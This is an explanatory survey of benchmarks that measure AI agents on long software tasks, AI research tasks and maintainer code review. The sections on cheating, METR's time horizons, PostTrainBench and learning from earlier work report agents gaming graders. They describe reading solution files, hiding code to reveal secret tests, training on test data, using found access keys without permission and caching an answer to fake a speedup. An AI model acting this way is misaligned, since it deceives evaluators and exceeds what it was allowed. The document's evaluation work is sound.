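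In 124 runs, the agent stopped on its own before the limit. Li and colleagues attribute many of these early exits to overconfidence. On one task, seven different models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. The models may all have failed to check their work, or the grader may have enforced a requirement that the instructions left unclear. Given OpenAI's audits, it would be worth checking the task before attributing the result to the models.

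The low scores on these benchmarks don't measure what share of long software projects agents can complete. Feng and colleagues removed tasks that Codex could do, and Li and colleagues adjusted theirs until they were challenging for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Desai and colleagues also selected for difficulty. The scores are more useful for following progress on fixed tasks, and they may rise quickly, as they did on SWE-bench Pro. Agents may also do better on other long benchmarks. Desai and colleagues cite Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, which claims in its subtitle that AI "can already do some weeks-long coding tasks".

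### Partial credit

Suppose a task has ten subtasks and an agent completes nine. Under all-or-nothing grading, it scores 0, the same as an agent that did nothing. If the grader gives each subtask equal weight, it scores 0.9. Li and colleagues calculate the score as

R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ

where rₖ is the result on subtask k, from 0 to 1, and wₖ is its weight. The weights can matter a lot. If the missing subtask is the final integration and has a weight of 5, while the others have a weight of 1, the score falls from 0.9 to 9/14, or 0.64.

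The all-or-nothing score better shows whether someone could use the result without finishing the job themselves. With a partial score of 0.9, more than 10% of the work may remain, because the last fault may take longer to find than everything else took to build. Averages can also hide serious damage. In LongCLI-Bench, agents passed at least 98% of the checks on existing features on average, but broke at least one in 12% to 30% of runs.

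Partial credit is more useful for comparing agents that rarely finish. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 10 of the 17 models completed no task perfectly, so all-or-nothing grading can't separate them. Of the 782 runs, 241 scored below 0.05, while 90 came close to passing, scoring from 0.75 to just under 0.95. Kimi K2.6 passed no tasks but had five of these near misses, including one at 0.94. If such a model improved, its partial scores would rise first.

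Average completion and pass rate can also rank agents differently. An agent that completes nine tenths of every task has an average of 0.9 and a pass rate of zero. An agent that finishes half of its tasks and makes no progress on the rest scores 0.5 on both. The first may suit a developer who plans to complete the work anyway, and the second may suit one who wants to delegate it, so a benchmark should report both measures.

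### How often agents cheat

Longer runs give agents more opportunities to look for weaknesses in the grader. Desai and colleagues had a language model read all 1,300 SWE-Marathon runs, along with the grader's output, and rate each from 0 (honest work) to 1. In 13.8% of runs, the rating was 0.3 or more, which meant that the agent had taken at least one step towards an exploit, such as reading a solution file. In 10.2%, the rating was at least 0.85 and the submitted work contained a deliberate attempt to bypass the grader.

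None of these 132 submissions earned credit, which is good evidence that the defences work against recognisable cheating. Other cheating may still have succeeded, because a method that left no trace would have escaped both the grader and the review. The authors therefore treat their rates as lower bounds.

Cheating rates differed greatly between models. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The scaffold also seems to matter. In the smaller set of failures sorted by cause, cheating accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures in the open-source scaffold Terminus 2 and 24% in OpenAI's own Codex. A model's cheating rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the tasks, the scaffold and the instructions.

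### The ceiling of METR's task suite

Cheating has an even larger effect on METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's suite, which combines a set of very short tasks, RE-Bench, and HCAST, which is a varied collection of software tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the current version take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those and uses estimates for the other 26.

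For the measured tasks, METR uses the geometric mean of the professionals' successful times. These times are harder to measure for longer tasks, because each attempt costs more and failed attempts don't count.

A lack of long tasks also makes the horizon very sensitive to a few results. The formula for the success curve can be rearranged to give the horizon h from the success rate p on tasks of length t:

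h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If β is 1, for example, a model that solves 80% of 16-hour tasks would have a horizon of 64 hours, and one that solves 90% would have a horizon of 144 hours. With 31 tasks, those success rates differ by only about three tasks. Changing the assumed human time for the longest tasks would also shift the result.

The measure can become unstable when a model cheats. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

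| How METR counts the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Each way of counting cheating has a problem. If it counts as failure, the model gets no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly. If it counts as success, the result includes work nobody could use. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

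METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

METR could close the loopholes, make the rules against cheating clearer, and rerun the affected tasks. This would show whether the model can complete them without cheating, but METR would have to run them again whenever a model found a new loophole. Even then, the suite would need more long tasks to measure the strongest models well.

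### Whether long tasks measure anything that short ones don't

An agent that succeeds at each of four independent repairs 80% of the time will complete all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A low score on a long task may therefore just reflect ordinary errors adding up. But if the agent completes all four only 10% of the time, the gap from 41% needs another explanation. Earlier edits may have damaged the code, or the agent may have lost track of its goal.

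Peng and colleagues propose measuring this gap directly. The designer divides a long task into stages that can each be checked, then starts the agent at each stage with all the earlier work correctly done. If the agent passes stage i with probability qᵢ, the predicted success rate for the whole task is the product of these probabilities. The designer also runs the same agent, with the same tools and scaffold, on the whole task from start to finish. The "horizon residual" compares the two:

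Γ = ln(predicted success / observed success)

In this made-up example, Γ = ln(0.41/0.10) = 1.41. A value near zero would mean that results on short tests are enough to predict results on long ones. A positive value would mean that agents do worse on the whole task than their performance on the parts suggests, although we couldn't tell why from the value alone.

Peng and colleagues reviewed nine studies of long tasks but did not run the test themselves. They found no study that made the full comparison. SWE-Marathon, for instance, measures success on whole projects but not on their separate stages.

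The closest studies suggest that an agent's earlier changes can make its later work harder. In *ChainSWE*, agents worked through sequences of bugs in the same project. They fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own previous changes. These averages don't show whether the problem arises only after a failed repair or also when the earlier changes passed their tests.

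The gap looks larger in another benchmark, *SWE-Milestone*. Scores were around 80% or higher for separate stages, while the best score for continuous work on one codebase was 38%. Compounding failures could produce a gap of this size. If each stage in a chain of nine has an 80% chance of success and depends on all the earlier ones, the average success rate across the nine is also 38%. The real tasks may have fewer dependencies, in which case something else must be lowering the score.

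The length of an agent's working history is another possible cause. In SWE-Marathon, the scaffold had to summarise earlier work in 71 Terminus 2 runs, and none of them succeeded, compared with 8.9% of runs without a summary. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Peng and colleagues point out that the summaries may have caused the failures or may just have been more common in runs that were already going badly. A researcher could test this by running the same tasks with and without summaries and keeping everything else the same.

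The full comparison would also take many runs. With 20 runs for each of the four repairs and 20 for the whole task, Peng and colleagues' approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.0 to 2.8 around the residual of 1.41. So even after 100 runs, a fourfold shortfall would be barely distinguishable from no shortfall. Dividing a task into stages can also reveal part of the answer. LongCLI-Bench showed how much a plan can help, so an agent that is told the goal of each stage may do better for that reason alone.

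Long tasks are still the best way to find out whether an agent can finish a long project under given conditions. It is unclear whether they also reveal a weakness that shorter tasks miss. If any such weakness turned out to be small, benchmark designers could replace many expensive projects with carefully chosen stages.

### What a harder benchmark needs and costs

These benchmarks set longer tasks than SWE-bench, but they still fix the requirements at the start. A more realistic task would change the requirements partway through. For example, after building a payment system for one currency, the agent might learn that customers will pay in several. The grader would then have to check the new behaviour, confirm that unrelated features still work and drop any tests that the change has made incorrect.

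Some benchmarks already come close to this. *SlopCodeBench* (Peng et al.) has agents repeatedly extend their own programs. No agent completed any of its 36 problems, and the structure of the code deteriorated in 77% of runs. A maintainer reviewing the code might notice this decline, but ordinary tests can miss it because they check what a program does, not how hard it will be to change.

Tasks should also use large existing systems that models haven't seen in training. Private company code would be suitable, but companies rarely have a reason to share it. Benchmark developers can write new projects instead, but this takes a lot of labour. Feng and colleagues spent an average of 40 hours on each LongCLI-Bench task, or about 800 hours for only 20 tasks.

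Human baselines could cost far more than running the models. If 20 tasks took people 100 hours each, three attempts at every task would take 6,000 hours and cost $600,000 at an assumed rate of $100 an hour, before allowing for people who fail or give up. Li and colleagues spent about $11 per task on an average model. A complete round of SWE-Marathon, with five runs of every task, costs tens of thousands of dollars. It would be cheaper to time people on a random sample of the long tasks and use those times to correct the estimates for the rest.

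Designers need to test whether graders can be exploited before they release a benchmark. Desai and colleagues cite a study that found exploitable graders in more than 15% of tasks across five major benchmarks. For SWE-Marathon, they had an agent look for ways to cheat on every candidate task and fixed the weaknesses it found. They also restricted network access in some tasks and searched the finished runs for signs of cheating. Designers have to repeat this work as models improve, because newer agents may find exploits that earlier ones missed.

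Keeping the tasks private protects them from contamination but makes their faults harder for outsiders to find. OpenAI was able to audit SWE-bench Pro because 731 of its tasks were public. The makers of a private benchmark could give independent engineers access to a random sample of tasks, including some that models pass, and publish the share found to be faulty.

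## Benchmarks of AI research with automatic scoring

Software tasks are usually scored as pass or fail, while AI research tasks are more often scored by how much an agent improves a number, such as a model's accuracy or training time. Automatic benchmarks of AI research therefore tend to have four parts: a starting solution, a metric, a budget of time or money, and a reference score from a human expert or a published paper.

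### Putting different metrics on one scale

An average over many tasks needs a common scale, because one task may measure accuracy and the next may measure seconds. The usual conversion is

normalised score = (agent − start) / (reference − start)

Suppose the starting solution has an accuracy of 40%, the reference reaches 60% and the agent reaches 70%. The normalised score is (70 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 1.5, so the agent improved on the starting solution by 1.5 times as much as the reference did. A score of 0 means the agent made no improvement, and 1 means it matched the reference. The formula also works for metrics where lower is better, such as training time, because both differences change sign.

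The score depends heavily on the choice of reference. If the expert had stopped at 42%, the same agent would score 15, and one such task could dominate the average. A score of 1 can also mean very different things, since one reference may be an afternoon's work and another the best published result in a field.

### Tasks from published papers

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri et al., 2026) has 20 tasks taken from 17 machine-learning papers and uses the best published results as references. In one task, the agent has to build a system that solves short maths word problems, and the reference accuracy is 94.2%. The agent has 24 hours on one GPU and no starting code. It has to write code that trains a model to answer the test questions, and can't answer them itself.

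Without a starting solution, the scale needs another zero point, and Lupidi and colleagues use the worst score that any agent achieved on the task. They also transform the scores before normalising them:

φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − best possible score|

On this scale, going from 90% to 99% counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%, because each step removes nine tenths of the remaining errors. If 40% were the worst score in the example above, the agent's result would rise from 1.5 to 1.71. Adding a weaker agent to the comparison can raise the scores of all agents that fall short of the reference, which is one drawback of this zero point.

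Lupidi and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and scaffold, with at least ten runs per task. Agents beat the published result on four of the 20 tasks, and the best combination had an average normalised score of about 0.40. More than 40% of runs didn't produce a valid submission. The models running the agents, which included GPT-4o, o3-mini and gpt-oss-120b, date from 2024 and 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current agents. Agents may also have had worse models to build on than the researchers whose results they were compared with, because the ready-made models provided to them dated from 2021 or earlier.

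Agents can succeed on AIRS-Bench by applying a known method well. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) instead tries to make them devise their own. It takes the code behind five papers from 2025 and removes each paper's proposed method, but keeps the data, the evaluation scripts and the older methods used for comparison. One paper, for example, proposed a better way to split materials-science text into the units that a language model reads. The agent has 12 hours and $10 of model use to find its own way to do this, and the grader tests the result on 12 sub-tasks. To check that the published scores were achievable, the researchers restored the original methods and reproduced the scores with only small deviations.

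ResearchGym divides the agent's score by the published score, without subtracting the starting point. In the earlier example, the agent would score 70/60 = 1.17, and an agent that left the starting solution untouched would score 40/60 = 0.67, even though it made no progress toward the published score.

An agent based on GPT-5 beat the older methods in only one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. It tended to stop improving after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that it managed its time badly, trusted weak ideas too much and had trouble coordinating parallel experiments. But the one successful run also beat the paper's own method, which the machine-learning conference ICML had highlighted. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between what they could do occasionally and what they did reliably.

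The researchers chose papers that were probably published too late to be in the tested models' training data. Newer models may have been trained on them, in which case the task may test recall more than invention. A benchmark of this kind needs new papers for each generation of models.

### Ten hours to train a model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. It pairs each of four small raw models with each of seven tests in maths, science, coding, tool use, writing and health advice, which makes 28 tasks. For each task, the agent gets ten hours on one GPU and access to the web, but no code or training data. The agent may not train on the test questions, alter the grader or submit a different model. A language model checks for violations, and a run that breaks the rules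 gets the raw model's score.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The raw model solved none of the 20 problems in a first check. The agent found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove examples that overlapped with the test, and started training on 203,000 examples. The command timed out almost six hours later, with training 38% complete, and the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples. The trained model then wouldn't load, and the agent traced the problem to a missing configuration file. The final model solved 37.3% of the problems. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

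The overall score is a weighted average that gives more weight to tests with a smaller gap between the raw models and their makers' official post-trained versions. With these weights, the share of the overall gap that an agent closes equals the plain average of its normalised scores on the seven tests. The raw models average 7.5% and the official versions 51.1%. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, reached 23.2%, closing 36% of the gap.

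Some of that gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the required format. One of the raw models scored 8.5% on a science test where random guessing would give 25%. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raised the raw models' average to 18.1%. That increase is about two thirds of the best agent's gain.

Agents sometimes beat the official versions on a single test. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on the tool-use test, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google's developers needed a model that was good at many things, while the agent could improve its score on one test at the expense of other abilities. However, Rank and colleagues note that official post-training takes thousands of GPU hours, and the agent had ten.

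Scores have risen quickly since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026), published in November, reports 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, or 66% of the way to the official versions. That agent is ahead of the official versions on tool use (94% against 85%), but far behind on creative writing (26% against 70%) and competition maths (7.5% against 29%).

The paper's own system scored 39.0% with the model GLM-5.2, compared with 31.7% for the same model in Claude Code. The system chooses candidate methods from a library of more than 300 papers, then changes one part of the training process at a time to see what helps. It switched to a different training strategy 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. Agents' tendency to stick with their first approach may therefore be partly a problem with the scaffold, which is easier to fix than the model.

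*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems designed to score higher on PostTrainBench and presents a way to produce many similar tasks for training agents. A high score from an agent trained on many such tasks would be weaker evidence of its ability at other kinds of AI research. Some agents also cheated by training on the test data, submitting models that others had already post-trained, or using access keys they found to generate data without permission.

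### How agents reach their scores

A final score doesn't show whether an agent had a good idea at once, needed many attempts, or found a good solution and then lost it. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at what happened during the runs. They gave seven models three attempts at each of 36 tasks, for 756 runs. The tasks come from AutoLab, a recent benchmark in the same family as PostTrainBench and MLS-Bench, another test of whether AI systems can build better AI. They include developing models, solving puzzles, and making computer systems or GPU code faster. Each task has a correct but deliberately poor starting solution, an expert's solution as the reference, and a time limit of 2 to 12 hours. Scores run from 0 to 1.

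Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average, 0.739. The strongest and weakest models differed by 0.237 in their average over three attempts, but by only 0.122 in their best attempt. So the weaker models could often find a good solution, but less consistently than the stronger ones.

The researchers computed three further measures from the grader's output and the logs:

- **Solution framing** is high if the agent's best score so far rises early and far.
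- **Execution** is high if the agent's changes run and produce correct results.
- **Feedback control** is high if the agent keeps its best solution and recovers when a change makes things worse.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same final score (0.663 and 0.652) and the same score for framing, but they worked very differently. GPT-5.5 tested about ten versions per run, and its first version reached 45% of its eventual best score. Gemini tested only two or three, and its first version reached 84% of its best. GPT-5.5 scored higher on execution (0.958 against 0.889) and Gemini on feedback control (0.920 against 0.858). Gemini recovered from setbacks less well than GPT-5.5 despite its higher feedback control score, but it had few setbacks because it tested so few versions.

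The measure of framing also has a weakness: it uses the same score as the final result, so an agent with an excellent idea but a faulty implementation looks like one with a poor idea. Li, Yang and colleagues accept that their measures are only proxies. The measures are most useful for comparing kinds of task. On GPU code, agents struggled to find improvements but rarely lost them. In model development, the average execution score was 98.5%, but agents often ended with a version worse than their best.

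A better scaffold can prevent some of these losses. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 study how a weaker model, LongCat-2.0, behaved on three system tasks and then revise that model's scaffold. The new scaffold included instructions to save each verified improvement, try a bigger change when progress stalled, and restore the best version before finishing. The average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on other system tasks, with no clear gain on other kinds of task.

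### Learning from earlier work

Researchers improve partly because they remember what failed. To see whether agents benefit in the same way, Li, Yang and colleagues stopped each run near its midpoint and continued it twice, once with the agent's history intact and once with its history, notes and code comments erased, leaving only the current solution. They then compared the next version each continuation produced.

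Six of the seven models did better on average with their history, with gains ranging from 0.036 for Opus 4.7 to 0.145 for LongCat-2.0. Memory helped agents avoid dead ends and reuse settings that had worked, but it sometimes kept them relying on a wrong conclusion from earlier in the run.

A second experiment tested whether lessons carry over to new tasks. Each model wrote a short file of lessons from one completed task and then used it on other tasks of the same kind. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the weakest model without lessons, improved the most, by 0.093. Its lessons were mostly about checking constraints and undoing bad changes, and the number of its runs that scored zero fell from 13 out of 57 to none. Opus 4.7's average score hardly changed. In one task it spent six rounds on a caching trick from its earlier work, but almost every input was new, so caching could only slow things down.

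Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell slightly, but its best score on one task, computing a cryptographic function faster, rose by 0.62. Gemini used a trick from its earlier task to store the answer during the warm-up and return it when the timing began, so the computation was no faster. Someone looking only at the final scores could have counted this as a striking example of learning.

### How much of the work is new

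The researchers also took the best of each model's three solutions to each task, 252 in all, and had Opus 4.8 sort them by type. The largest group, 111 solutions (44%), stacked several established techniques on a standard approach. People reviewed every solution Opus labelled a new approach and agreed with three of those labels. In one of these three solutions, Kimi-K2.7-Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how each part of the picture was moving. Another 16 solutions exploited weaknesses in the evaluation, and GPT-5.5 produced half of them.

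Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that current agents are more like engineers who optimise things than like independent researchers. Their finding on novelty is suggestive but has two problems. Nobody checked the solutions that Opus had classified as ordinary, so the true number of new approaches may be higher than three. The study also lacks a human comparison. Most skilled engineers given a few hours to improve the same programs would probably combine known techniques too, since that is a sensible way to get a good score quickly.

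### How quickly fixed metrics fall

Agents have made fast progress where the goal and the metric stay fixed. For example, they nearly completed CORE-Bench within fifteen months. In another example, Anthropic asks each new model to make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

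How far Mythos Preview exceeds the human depends on the scale. If we normalise the speedups, with 1 as the start and the human's 4 as the reference, the model scores (52 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 17. If we use the running time instead, the human removes 75% of it and the model 98%, for a score of 1.3. With the logarithm of the speedup, the score is 2.9. The logarithm is probably the fairest choice because it treats each doubling of speed as equal progress. On all three scales, the model is ahead of what a person can do in a working day, but we don't know what a person could do in a month.

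In April 2026, Anthropic published a test of agents as automated alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as intended. The research problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The normalised score was again the share of this gap that a method recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents working in parallel recovered 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 in computing.

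The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The winning result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This is a serious caveat, because a supervision method is only useful if it works on the large models people want to supervise.

The comparison with people is also hard to interpret without knowing what each side spent. Two people working full time for a week would work about 80 hours and cost $12,000 at an assumed $150 an hour, excluding computing, so the agents may have cost more in total. We also can't tell from two end points whether the people were still improving when they stopped.

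### Scores as curves against money and time

In METR's *Metrics of Agent Ability* (2026), Tom Cunningham describes both agents and people with curves showing the score they reach at each level of spending. A single score is enough to describe an agent whose curve flattens early, but if the curve keeps rising, the score depends heavily on when the tester stopped.

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Opus 4.7 cost about $90 per task and GPT-5.5 about $16.50. Opus had the higher average score for a single attempt (0.739), but the best of three GPT-5.5 attempts scored 0.772, and the three together cost less than one Opus attempt. So which model looks better depends on whether we fix the number of attempts or the budget. However, picking the best attempt requires a grader that can identify it, and many research problems have no such grader.

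We can read several measures from the curves. Suppose people improve a program at a steady cost of $2,500 per 1%. An agent finds a 1% improvement after spending $500 and reaches 2% after $2,000, but never gets further.

| Measure | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | What the agent achieves for $2,000 | 2% |
| Spending at fixed score | What the agent needs to reach 1% | $500 |
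| Human-equivalent spending | What people would need to match the agent's $2,000 result | $5,000 |
| Relative cost at fixed score | Human cost of a 1% gain divided by the agent's cost | 5 |
| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which the agent still matches people | $5,000 |
| Cost saving | The most money saved by using the agent first | $3,000 |

The agent stopped improving at $2,000, but the expenditure horizon is $5,000 because people need a budget of that size to catch up. If agents beat people at every budget, the curves don't cross and the expenditure horizon has no finite value, but the relative cost can still be used.

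METR (2026) tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time. Estimates from two experienced contributors imply that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then spent more than $10,000 on six agent runs that started from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,000, so even the best agents were ahead of people only for improvements of up to roughly 1%.

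Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest run tends to keep lucky ones. The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR timed their final code again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though METR thinks a maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes. The Decoder notes that the newest models could change these results.

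These gains are much smaller than Anthropic's 52-fold speedup, although both tasks are about training a small model faster. The likely reason is that Anthropic's starting code was less optimised. A person can make it four times faster in a day, so it must contain a lot of waste, while NanoGPT contestants had already removed waste from theirs over 78 records. Work at leading AI companies is probably more like NanoGPT where many people have already optimised the code, and more like Anthropic's task where nobody has had the time.

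Cost estimates should also include failed runs and experiments. Redwood Research puts the cost of a successful run at a model's 50% time horizon at roughly 3% of the human cost. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each success costs 3% / 0.5 = 6% of the human cost. That is still cheap, but it covers only running the model. Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the spending in most of METR's runs, and would cost much the same even if the model were free.

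### The question and the metric

In all of these benchmarks, as in the older ones, people choose the question and the metric. Even in ResearchGym, the agent looks for its own method but not its own goal. METR acknowledges that many parts of AI research don't consist of improving an existing metric.

Anthropic replies that choosing the question may matter less than it seems. It argues that major new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, agents that can only improve fixed metrics could still speed up AI development a great deal by letting each researcher direct much more work. How much of AI progress fits this description is an empirical question.

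Even where a metric exists, it may be too expensive to use. METR points out that it may take millions of dollars of computing to see whether a new method for training the largest models is better. Researchers therefore test ideas on small models first, and someone has to judge whether a gain there will hold at full scale. This judgement matters because a promising result can fail to carry over, as when the supervision method that recovered 97% of the gap in Anthropic's test didn't transfer cleanly. An agent that can't make this judgement may produce many useless improvements, and people would have to pay for large experiments to identify them.

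The forecasting test that came up in Owen's interviews would cover this part of the work by having an agent predict large-scale results from small experiments. Choosing the research question is harder to score automatically, which is one reason shadow evaluations rely on experts.

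## Code review by the people who maintain the software

Before a change enters a shared software project, a maintainer usually reads it. The project's tests show whether the code does certain things correctly. The maintainer also considers whether the change fits the rest of the codebase, is readable, includes documentation and tests, and leaves unrelated code alone. Many faults of this kind cause no problems at first. If an agent duplicates an existing function instead of using it, the program still works, but the next person to fix a bug in that function has to know that two copies exist.

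### METR's first comparison

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* compared test results with a full review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average. In one, the agent had to write a function that splits text by visible characters, so that an emoji made of several parts counts as one. The agent couldn't see the 26 tests the maintainers had written for this function.

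An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs (95% interval 19% to 57%). METR staff then read 15 of its solutions and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, and one had a fault in its core function that the maintainers' tests had missed. Solutions that failed the maintainers' tests had problems with testing, documentation, and formatting or typing at similar rates, so passing was of little use in predicting quality in those areas.

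Four passing solutions are too few to estimate a merge rate. If half of such solutions were mergeable, a sample of four would still contain none about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The agent's work also had some value, since METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a solution that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. This is a rough estimate by people who didn't maintain the projects, and METR notes that smaller projects often have lower standards.

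### Blind review by four maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a larger study with actual maintainers as reviewers: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI pull requests on 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, whose tests come from the original human fixes. The main sample was the 265 pull requests that had passed the tests. METR assumed that maintainers would reject solutions that failed them. This seems fair, since a separate check of failed solutions on 27 issues found only one issue where valid work had failed the tests.

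The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human-written changes that their projects had merged. They knew that some submissions came from people but not which ones. For each submission, they decided whether to accept it or request changes, gave their main reason, and rated how close it was to mergeable. METR spread different solutions to the same issue over several rounds and found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient when they saw an issue again.

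On average, the share of solutions that maintainers would merge was 24.2 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests (standard error 2.7), after the correction for reviewer noise explained below. About half of the solutions that passed would therefore not have been merged. Across the three projects, the gap ranged from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest. Pytest and Sphinx had one reviewer each, so we can't tell whether these differences come from the projects or the reviewers.

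| Model | Solutions that passed the tests | 50% time horizon by tests | By maintainers | Reasons for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min | Mostly failed the tests |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min | More faults in core functions than 3.5 Sonnet, despite more accepted work |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min | Fewer failed tests than 3.7 Sonnet, but more rejections for code quality alone |
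| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min | Much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min | Better code quality than Opus 4 |

Maintainers rejected some changes over style or project conventions, and others because they didn't fix the issue or broke something else. Better tests could catch many of these functional faults, but code quality needs a different kind of grading.

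The time horizons make the comparison look more precise than it is. Most SWE-bench tasks fall within a narrow range of lengths, so METR had to extrapolate to find the task length at which success would be 50%. METR considers it well supported that tests greatly overstate the horizon, but it draws no confident conclusion about how quickly either horizon is growing.

### The correction for reviewer noise

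Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although their projects had merged all of them. Reviewers differ in taste, and the same reviewer may be stricter on some days than on others. If a perfectly good change has a 68% chance of acceptance, a raw score of 34% for a model is better than it looks. METR divides by the human rate:

corrected score = 34% / 68% = 50%

Without this correction, the average gap between tests and maintainers grows from 24.2 to 34.9 points.

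The division rests on the assumption that reviewers sometimes reject good work but never accept bad work. A more general version is

q = (m − f) / (s − f)

where q is the true share of mergeable solutions, m is the share that reviewers accept, s is their acceptance rate for good work and f is their acceptance rate for bad work. METR's correction sets s to 0.68 and f to 0. If reviewers also accepted 10% of bad solutions, the model in the example would have a corrected score of (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%.

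The estimate of s is uncertain too. It is based on 47 human changes, and its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%. The corrected score in the example could therefore be from about 43% to 63%, even if f is zero. METR's intervals for the trend don't include this uncertainty. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would make s too high and the agents' corrected scores too low.

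The progress ratings offer a check that depends less on the correction. Maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to a mergeable state, so they agreed much more on this than on the final decision. When METR counted a solution as successful if it passed the tests and exceeded 80% progress, the uncorrected gap was 23.8 points. Reviewers' fussiness over final details is therefore unlikely to explain most of the main result.

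### Has the merge rate improved?

METR also found that the corrected merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5). An approximate 95% interval runs from 1 point faster to 20 points slower. The difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR kept only models that were the best available at release. In scikit-learn, the trend was reversed. METR therefore considers the evidence for slower improvement weak.

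The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* reanalysed the merge rates and concluded that AI models hadn't become better programmers for over a year. It left out each model in turn and predicted its merge rate from a line fitted to the others. A constant predicted better than a rising line, with a mean squared error of 0.0100 compared with 0.0129.

This is weak evidence that progress had stopped. The two errors mean that predictions typically missed by about 11 and 10 percentage points. With only five models, a constant can easily predict better than a sloping line even when there is a real trend, because each line is fitted to four noisy points. The merge rate also doesn't show changes in the kinds of failure. Opus 4 had only a few more acceptances than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality.

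Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the post, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, point out that the sample mixes companies' largest models with smaller ones. It also leaves out Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which many users considered a clear improvement. The newest model in METR's sample was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The blogger knew of no equally careful measurement of merge rates for later models. The closest evidence for 2026 models comes from benchmarks that imitate maintainers' judgement, not from a new blind review.

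### How realistic the review was

Each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments. The human changes in the comparison were the versions that projects merged, often after several rounds of review. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents were unable to produce mergeable code, or that the study compares them with people on equal terms. Better instructions about project standards might have prevented many of the reviewers' complaints.

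A follow-up study could return rejected work to the agent with the maintainer's comments and record how much time people spend on it before the maintainer accepts it. METR suggests comparing the time agents and people take to produce a finished change. An agent that needs two short comments may save a lot of work even if its first version is never acceptable.

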